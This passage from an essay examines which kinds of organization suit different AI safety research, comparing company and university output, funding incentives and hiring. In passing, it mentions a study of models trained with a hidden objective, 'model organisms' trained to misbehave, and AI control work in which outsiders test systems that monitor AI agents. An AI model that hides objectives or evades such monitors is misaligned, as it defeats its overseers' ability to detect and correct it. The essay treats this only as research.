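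Testing is the hardest case because it needs both access and credibility, and the company that grants the access is the one under test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that companies have a reason to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside group to design the tests solves only part of the problem, since a company may prefer to hire whoever sets the easier test. An institute that refuses payment avoids this, but it still depends on the company for future access.

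The choice for theory is the closest of the five, because students need an acceptable thesis even when their professor is patient. Byrnes and Wentworth might have struggled to find a supervisor for their work.

### Interpretability as a test

Researchers study interpretability in companies, start-ups, nonprofits and universities, and some do it alone. If the table is right, early work on small models should mostly happen outside companies, and work on frontier models inside them.

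Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. One example that fits is the work of Hoagy Cunningham's small team, which tried sparse autoencoders on public models before Anthropic applied them to a commercial one. But applied interpretability looks more like company work. Under "pragmatic interpretability", the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists three outputs, two from Google DeepMind and one led by Anthropic. The Anthropic-led study, in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, has 35 authors, more than a university group could easily put on one experiment.

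Some alignment work has been done outside the kind of organization that seems to suit it. Anthropic was experimenting with sparse autoencoders on a tiny model at about the same time as Cunningham's team, although a university could have done that work. Shared tools have also been built without a focused research organization. Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, as an independent researcher before he joined Google DeepMind.

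The likely reason is that small-model experiments are cheap and quick, so almost any form can support them. The six properties are more useful for ruling forms out than for choosing the best one. They narrow the choice substantially only when a problem requires something most organizations can't provide, such as access to an unreleased model.

### Do companies neglect some topics?

If companies direct their researchers towards profitable work, they will probably give some safety topics little attention. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated appeal by a grantmaking fund, argues that companies "largely neglect" interpretability of small models, alignment theory and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). The fund supports researchers at nonprofits and universities, so it benefits if donors believe this.

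Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic. Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 covered seven other topics. None of the 80 was mainly about AI control or risks from interactions between AI systems.

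These figures support the fund's claim about theory, since only two papers dealt with fundamentally safer designs, the category that included the mathematics of agents. But they contradict its claim about robustness, which was the third most common topic. Companies may do more robustness work than they publish, because a paper on how to stop an attack can help the attacker.

For each topic, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three, especially usefulness. Interpretability is harder to explain this way, because few customers notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its share may reflect Anthropic's values and history, since by their count Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers (elsewhere they give the total as 19). That lead may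 be exaggerated. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post sharing the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability output.

The predictions that Delaney and colleagues drew from these incentives have had mixed success. They expected companies to keep neglecting "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Anthropic's hidden-objective study was this kind of work, though Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might act against the usual incentives. They were more accurate in predicting that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Redwood Research developed the idea, and by 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were inviting outsiders to test the systems that monitored their agents.

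The newer count by Strauss and colleagues found that companies were concentrating increasingly on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers covered high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. But universities neglected these topics almost as much, at just 6%. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% against 12%.

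Commercial influence is clearest in one of the smaller categories, accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. The companies published 24 papers on it and the universities 28, a far narrower gap than in their output as a whole. Wrong answers annoy the companies' paying customers. Strauss and colleagues found that bias, which harms people who may not be customers, had become almost entirely an academic subject. Their classification is rough, so small differences between categories mean little.

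More recent counts don't separate papers by employer. *Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total. That is nearly twice the share Silva found for the same year, which shows how much the share depends on the definition of safety.

Staff numbers would be a better guide than papers, because companies publish selectively, but only rough guesses exist. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs. That is about half of the estimated total for all technical safety research, though most of these people work in the teams that prepare companies' models for release, and many would not appear in a count of safety staff. The review's details need checking, since a commenter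 from one organization it covers said the review listed three outputs under titles that didn't exist.

Industry money can also influence what outside researchers work on. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Those are useful subjects, but a theorist would have had little reason to apply. An independent donor can do more by funding topics that neither companies nor their funds support, as long as the donor checks every year or so that those topics are still neglected.

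### People and timing

One objection is that good researchers succeed in any form of organization, and that a method works when the technology is ready for it. Chris Olah, for example, worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. His presence explains Anthropic's interest in the subject better than its legal status or revenue does.

The automated alignment researcher is an even better example. OpenAI disbanded the team that was trying to build one, while Anthropic reported promising results in 2026. Both attempts were made by company safety teams, so organizational form can't explain the difference. Anthropic had far more capable models to work with, and its management was perhaps more willing to provide computing power.

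An organization's form still affects whom it can hire. Aghion and colleagues note that some scientists might refuse a company job at any salary, so only a university could hire them. Other researchers will work only at organizations that have frontier models. Jan Leike left one AI company for another, and a nonprofit would have found it hard to let him run the same experiments.

A funder should therefore usually choose the person first, then check whether the form stops them from doing the work. Moving a good group into a form that is better in theory could take a year of hiring and paperwork, so the move makes sense only if the group lacks something essential where it is. If the best of the five lie-detector researchers will work only at a university, the project should start there.
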